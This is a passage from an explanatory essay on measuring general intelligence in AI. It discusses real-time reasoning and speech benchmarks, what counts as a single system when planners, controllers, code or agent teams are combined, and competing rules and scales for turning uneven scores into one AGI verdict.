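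In tests by Wen and colleagues, combining fast thinking with planning was clearly better than relying on either one. When they cut the allowance from 32,000 tokens per step to 4,000, the planner's score alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the score of AgileThinker, which combines the two, fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. The fast model alone coped with short steps, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 when the games were difficult, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.50 for AgileThinker.

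Even 4,000 tokens is a generous allowance, however. Wen and colleagues also tested AgileThinker with an ordinary clock, and it again beat both models working alone, but each step lasted six minutes, which is far too slow for crossing a road in traffic. The design might also work with faster models and shorter steps, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Training with the clock running

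AgileThinker's designers decide in advance how to divide each step between planning and reacting. Schneider and colleagues instead wanted a single model to learn when to keep thinking and when to act. They point out that language models usually learn to reason on tasks that don't change while they think, such as mathematics problems, so their training doesn't penalise them for taking too long.

Schneider and colleagues trained a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, on versions of Frogger and Snake that kept running during the model's reasoning. If the model hadn't finished reasoning when the game advanced, it missed its chance to move. They also inserted each new state of the game into the model's reasoning as soon as it appeared, so that the model could revise its plan partway through. They began with a limit of 1,600 tokens per step and gradually reduced it, in some cases to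 50, or a few short sentences.

They then tested the model on a Frogger task that it had not practised, in which the frog has to cross a busy road and return to where it started. For comparison, they trained the same starting model in two other ways. One version learned in games that waited for it. The other had a fixed limit on how much it could think before each move, and had to answer when it reached the limit. With 50 tokens per step, the results were:

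| How the model learned | Won | Failed by not acting in time | Failed by making a bad move |
|---|---|---|---|
| In games that waited | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With a fixed limit on thinking | 24.2% | 0% | 75.8% |
| With the clock running, new observations and a shrinking allowance | 69.3% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

Hardware can't explain these differences, because all three versions started as the same model and each had 50 tokens per step. This is the clearest evidence that poor performance in real time is partly a lack of skill. The version with a fixed limit always acted in time but usually chose badly, so the skill involves judging when thinking longer is worth the delay, as well as thinking less.

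The evidence comes from one small model and two simple games. Schneider and colleagues measured time in tokens, and they could shrink the allowance only because they controlled the speed of the game, which isn't possible on a real road. They did not test whether the same training would help a model as capable as Astra, but their result gives developers a reason to try it before concluding they need faster chips.

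### Knowing when to speak

Live speech is a good test of the hardware explanation because some systems already respond quickly. Full-duplex speech models can listen and speak at the same time, so they can respond to an interruption while still speaking. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists commercial full-duplex systems from OpenAI, Google, xAI and ByteDance.

*D2* (2026) describes a way to convert turn-based speech models into full-duplex ones. One resulting model processes sound in 80-millisecond chunks and starts to reply about half a second after the user finishes. But in a test with short, artificial pauses in the middle of speech, it stayed quiet only 21% of the time. A version with chunks of just over a second stayed quiet 62% of the time, but took 1.4 seconds to start replying.

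The first model interrupts people because it can't reliably tell a pause from the end of a turn. It already responds quickly enough, so a faster chip wouldn't fix this. People use grammar, tone of voice and their knowledge of the speaker to tell the difference. For example, someone who stops after "I'd like to fly to" has obviously not finished. Waiting longer before every reply reduces interruptions, but it also slows the conversation for everyone, even those who have finished speaking.

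Speech systems also have to carry out tasks during a conversation, such as looking up a booking. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tests this with recordings of people who hesitate and correct themselves. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime completed the most tasks, at 60%. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest, with an average delay of 4.25 seconds, but didn't respond in 22 scenarios. A more traditional system, which passes the request through separate programs in sequence, always responded but took about ten seconds and completed 45% of the tasks. OpenAI and Google have since released newer speech models, so these results may understate what their current systems can do.

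*A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system that divides the work much as AgileThinker does, with a speech model handling the conversation while a separate language model works in the background. The combined system took its turn to speak every time. But a model that waits for the user to finish still did better on some measures, because it didn't call tools too early. If a caller says "a table for four, sorry, five", a system that acts immediately may book a table for four.

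Conversation also requires small signals of listening, such as "mm-hm". According to *τ-Voice* (2026), Arora and colleagues found in 2025 that speech models rarely gave these signals and often interrupted at the wrong moment. A person who did the same would seem inattentive or rude, even if they replied quickly.

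## Whether uneven results can yield one verdict

GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems, and completed 42% of a set of simulated robot-arm tasks and 44% of a set of real-time computer tasks. Anyone who wants a single verdict on Astra has to decide whether these results all belong to one system, and then how to combine them.

A profile assembled from separate tests may not describe any system a person could use. Claude Opus 5, for example, got its best paused-clock score by thinking at length and its best real-time score by answering quickly, and it can't do both at once.

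### What counts as one system

Many robots combine a slow planner with a fast controller, an arrangement that *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) calls hierarchical. AgileThinker pairs two language models in a similar way. The objection that such a pair is two systems, neither of which is general, would also apply to people, who have separate parts for planning and reacting. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away before feeling pain, because the spinal cord starts the movement before the brain responds.

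Who chooses the parts matters more. If the same planner and controller can fold shirts, load dishwashers and make beds, it is reasonable to call them one system. But if engineers install a new controller for each chore, they are supplying part of the ability.

A model can also write a program that controls the robot, as Claude did in Project Fetch. *CaPtain* (2026) reports that Astra, with a harness for writing code, succeeded in 94.0% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The model deserves credit for what its program does, much as someone who programs a sprinkler deserves credit for watering the garden even if they are asleep when it comes on.

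How much credit a model deserves depends on the commands available to it. *CaP-X* (2026) points out that earlier systems often relied on high-level commands designed by people, which makes it hard to separate the model's ability from the designers' help. If a program uses a ready-made command to grasp a mug, whoever wrote that command solved the problem of grasping. The harness in *CaPtain* reduces the designers' help by offering only 22 low-level commands for seeing, measuring and moving.

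A third possibility is that the model trains a specialist to act for it. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let eight AI agents choose how to control simulated robots. In one task, the agent had to win a soccer match by controlling two humanoid robots joint by joint. With a graphics processor and training software, agents trained a policy in 17 of 20 attempts and won four matches, always with a trained policy. Without these, they wrote the walking movements by hand and won none of 20. But the agents had a lot of help, because the researchers also gave them copies of the match to practise in and an example of how to train a policy.

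A shepherd who trains a dog is in a similar position to these agents. He deserves credit for getting the sheep into the pen, but not for being able to outrun them. People also use tools for much of their other work, such as a mathematician's pencil or a delivery driver's satnav. The table applies three possible standards to all four cases.

| Standard | Planner with a fast controller | Model that writes control code | Model that trains a specialist | Person with tools |
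|---|---|---|---|---|
| The skill must be inside the system | Counts if the controller is part of the system | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts with a hammer, but not with a satnav |
| Nobody may add a part for a particular task | Counts if one pair does every task | Counts if the commands are general | Counts if the model does the training itself | Counts if the tools are ordinary ones |
| The system must be a living body | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

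A living body is the only requirement that the person meets and all three machines fail. This requirement rules out every machine from the start, so it can't help anyone decide whether a machine is generally intelligent.

Requiring the skill to be inside the system is more reasonable, but if applied consistently, this standard would exclude much of what people do at work. A person who practises soccer changes her own brain, whereas an agent that trains a policy stores the skill in a separate model and may play no better without it. But a driver who follows a satnav also relies on a separate device to find the route.

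It would also remove the AI agents' usual way of coping with time pressure, which is to use a program. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,489 attempts and found that agents mostly chose each movement themselves when the simulation waited for them. When the simulation kept running, they used a program in 97% of attempts.

The standard that forbids adding a part for a particular task seems the best of the three. Like the coffee test, it checks whether a system can handle something its makers did not prepare it for. All three kinds of machine can meet it, but some machines of each kind will fail.

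### Networks and teams

What counts as one system is less clear when many AI agents work together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that are not AGIs individually. For a financial report, one agent might find news and company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends, and a fourth assign the work and write the summary. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a broad enough range of cognitive tasks.

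They would also accept, "in a weaker sense", a network that hires people for physical work, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work. This suits their interest in safety, but it would be a poor test of what machines can do, because hiring a person to do a job doesn't show that a machine can do it.

Pooling results can also make a team look more capable than it is. On 456 hard tasks from the exam by Wang and colleagues, Astra solved 34%, but 48% were solved by at least one of Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. A team of these three would reach 48% only if it knew which model to use for each task, or could try all of them.

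Some of the gain may come simply from having more attempts. The other two models solved 64 of the 303 tasks that Astra failed, or 21%. When Wang and colleagues reran Astra on 188 tasks it had failed, it solved about 16% of them.

### Four rules for combining scores

Even when the results clearly belong to one system, they may not be comparable across tasks. A score of 40% would be above the human average on the real-time tasks but far below it on the butter-delivery task. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a sample of adults, which would avoid this problem but require testing many people on every task.

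Suppose an AI system scores 90 on cognitive tasks, 45 on physical tasks and 40 on real-time tasks, all on a common scale, and the bar for AGI is 80. One rule might require the system to reach the bar in every domain, while a looser rule might require it to do so in most domains. Researchers could instead average the scores, or weight each domain by how much paid work it contains. The weights below are also hypothetical and are listed in the order cognitive, physical, real-time.

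| Rule | Result for the invented system | AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 80 in every domain | Reaches 80 in only one domain | No |
| Reach 80 in most domains | 1 of 3 domains | No |
| Reach 80 on average | (90 + 45 + 40)/3 ≈ 58.3 | No |
| Reach 80 on a weighted average (60/25/15) | 54 + 11.25 + 6 = 71.25 | No |
| Reach 80 on a weighted average (80/10/10) | 72 + 4.5 + 4 = 80.5 | Yes |
| Reach 80 in domains that contain most of the work (60/25/15) | 60% of the work | Yes |
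| Reach 80 in domains that contain most of the work (45/35/20) | 45% of the work | No |

The last two rows come closest to the wording of OpenAI's Charter. Under that rule, the invented system passes if cognitive tasks make up more than half of the work.

A weighted average is much harder for the invented system to pass. If physical and real-time tasks share the remaining weight equally, the system passes only when cognitive tasks get at least about 79% of the weight. By the narrowest count of physical jobs, all other jobs account for about 75% of American wages. Using that split to weight cognitive tasks at 75% and physical ones at 25% would give the system 78.75, just below the bar. But if cognitive tasks got 80% and the other two kinds got 10% each, a system that scored 100 on cognitive tasks and zero on everything else would reach the bar.

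The verdict can also change if researchers divide the domains differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count ten mental abilities. If the invented system scored 90 on each, and researchers added physical and real-time tasks as two more domains, it would reach the bar in 10 of 12. Its average would be (900 + 45 + 40)/12 ≈ 82, so it would pass under both rules without improving at anything. Physical and real-time tasks also overlap, so a robot that is too slow to catch a falling cup may lose points in both domains for the same weakness.

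Requiring a system to meet the bar in every domain avoids any argument about how to weight the domains, but the same rule can exclude most people. If the bar were the median adult and people's abilities were unrelated, only one adult in eight would pass in all of three domains, and about one in a thousand would pass in all of ten. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) notes that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The real shares would therefore be higher, but at least half of adults would still fail.

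### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

Fourati objects that a simple average allows excellent mathematics to make up for having no memory. He proposes a family of averages that limit this to different degrees:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in n domains, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. At p = 0, where the formula doesn't work, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. His final measure is the average result for values of p from −1 to 1.

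Applied to the ten abilities measured by Hendrycks and colleagues, this lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total given by Hendrycks and colleagues.)

GPT-5's score falls so far mainly because it got zero for storing long-term memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. Using a score of 1% would have given about 39%. Nobody can measure a model's memory precisely enough to justify the difference between those two results.

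The invented system has no scores near zero, so the choice of average matters less. Its ordinary average is 58.3 and its geometric mean is 54.5. But with weights of 80/10/10, the geometric mean lowers its score from 80.5 to 77.4 and turns a pass into a fail.

Fourati's criticism does not affect the 100% threshold set by Hendrycks and colleagues, because no system can reach it by offsetting a weakness in one area with strength in another. Averaging affects only how close to AGI a system appears to be.

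Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses depends on the work. A nurse may have to work out a dose, find a vein and react when the patient faints, and even excellent arithmetic won't help with finding the vein. A company can more easily divide its work, letting an AI system do the accounts while people run the warehouse. A single rule for the whole economy will be wrong for one of these cases.

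### Comparing AI with people who have limited time

Some researchers would replace the single threshold with a scale. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo calls a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task.

A one-second AGI would have to be better than people at recognising objects and judging whether sentences are grammatical. A one-hour AGI would have to be better at sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at founding a company or writing an operating system. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can usually break longer projects into parts. To describe more powerful systems, he defines a (*t*, *n*)-AGI as one that can beat any group of *n* people working together for time *t*.

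In the comments, Ngo explains that his scale compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. A one-second AGI could therefore take a minute to recognise a falling cup. The scale measures how much work a system can do coherently, not how quickly it acts.

One commenter objected that people bring years of learning to a one-second task. The physicist Edward Witten, for example, could immediately answer questions about string theory that the AI systems of the time could not answer at all. Ngo replied that it would be unfair to choose questions an expert has already spent months studying, and that a fair comparison would count those months as part of the task. This seems right, but the tester then has to decide how much earlier learning to count, which can change a one-second task into a one-month task.

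The same commenter thought that tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. A person might take a month either to summarise a 10,000-page book or to develop a new kind of laser sensor, but only the sensor requires inventing many new concepts. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together in time than people would otherwise predict. Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5.2 built an operating system in eight days is evidence about one of Ngo's examples of a month-long task. A one-month AGI would have to beat most experts at *most* tasks of that length, so this result alone doesn't make Fable one.

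### Five levels of generality

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality. The generality scale has five levels, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task.

| Level | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
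| 1 | A single task | AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go |
| 2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's driverless car |
| 3 | Tasks in several different domains | ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 4 | Tasks in most human cognitive domains | None |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

Waymo's car scores lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on generality but higher on efficacy, because it acts directly in the physical world. Claude acts mainly through people, as it did when it directed a blogger to his coffee, though it can also use computer tools. Separating generality from efficacy is useful for regulators, who may need to worry about a narrow system that can injure or kill someone.

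However, the scale for generality treats physical tasks inconsistently. It places Waymo's car at level 2 for driving, but levels 4 and 5 mention only cognitive tasks, so a robot that could do every household chore might never get past level 3. The scale also doesn't settle how to combine results across domains, since level 4 requires success in most domains and level 5 in all of them.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that the ratings depend on what counts as one system. Because adding tools or memory to a model can greatly change its profile, they ask when one agent becomes a different one. They give no precise answer but recommend reassessing agents regularly as people use them in new ways.

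### Measuring how fast a system learns

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, argues that human intelligence isn't general either. Evolution prepared people for tasks that mattered to their survival, and people are poor at many others. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, plays much worse than a good chess program. Goldfeder and colleagues think he seems good only because people compare him with other people.

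Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had rejected this argument in December 2025. They said it confused general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

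That is true, but it matters only if "general" means able to do anything at all. Someone can want a machine with the same range of abilities as a person without believing that this range includes every possible task. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the name of a whole field's goal matters, because it might lead researchers to limit themselves to imitating humans. This is a reason to choose a better name than AGI, but not to stop measuring how much of the human range machines can match.

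They propose a different goal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they can't. Researchers would measure the system by how quickly it learned new skills. An agent that trained a soccer policy would get credit for adapting, and a tester would record how long the training took.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized AI systems to do best, and conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, most of which nobody will ever face. The tasks people care about often have a lot in common, so learning one can help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but warn that unrelated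 tasks can also interfere with each other.

The goal set by Goldfeder and colleagues is in some ways harder to reach than AGI, because the system must be able to surpass people at *every* human task, including physical ones. Measuring its overall speed of learning also requires a rule for combining results across tasks. If a system learns accounting in an hour but takes a year to learn to change a nappy, its overall speed depends on how much each task counts. Goldfeder and colleagues include tasks beyond human ability only if they are useful, but leave others to define usefulness.

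### The case for keeping a line

The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the idea behind all these measures, telling Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". She called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". She argues that different problems require different abilities, and that some abilities conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, for example, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners.

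A threshold for general intelligence doesn't require a single ability behind everything people do, and Gopnik may be right that there isn't one. There is probably no single athletic ability either, and a build that helps a shot-putter may slow down a runner. The decathlon still produces a winner because officials have agreed on ten events and a table for converting times and distances into points. AI researchers have not agreed on anything similar, so companies can choose the tests that suit their products.

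Institutions sometimes need a yes or no, even if researchers would prefer a profile of abilities. Aguilera Briones points out that AGI must be defined before anyone can settle whether it has arrived, whether a regulation applies or whether a contractual right has ended. He tested a claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on performance, not under definitions based on a psychological profile or on efficient learning.

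Forecasters also need a fixed definition, and so do governments whose policies mention AGI. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that differing definitions could change how officials apply these policies. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, said that no regulation could fit all the definitions.

These are good reasons to have *a* line, but it doesn't have to be for AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI replaced their AGI line with dates, and AI developers already use separate thresholds for dangerous abilities. Similarly, a driving examiner has to pass or fail each candidate, but for a motorcycle, car or lorry licence rather than for driving in general.

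A narrower line still has to specify which system it applies to. In the robot tests by Wang and colleagues, Astra succeeded at 34% of the hard tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and at 22% in Anthropic's Claude Code. If a law covered any model that scored above 30%, a customer could exempt Astra by switching from Codex to Claude Code.
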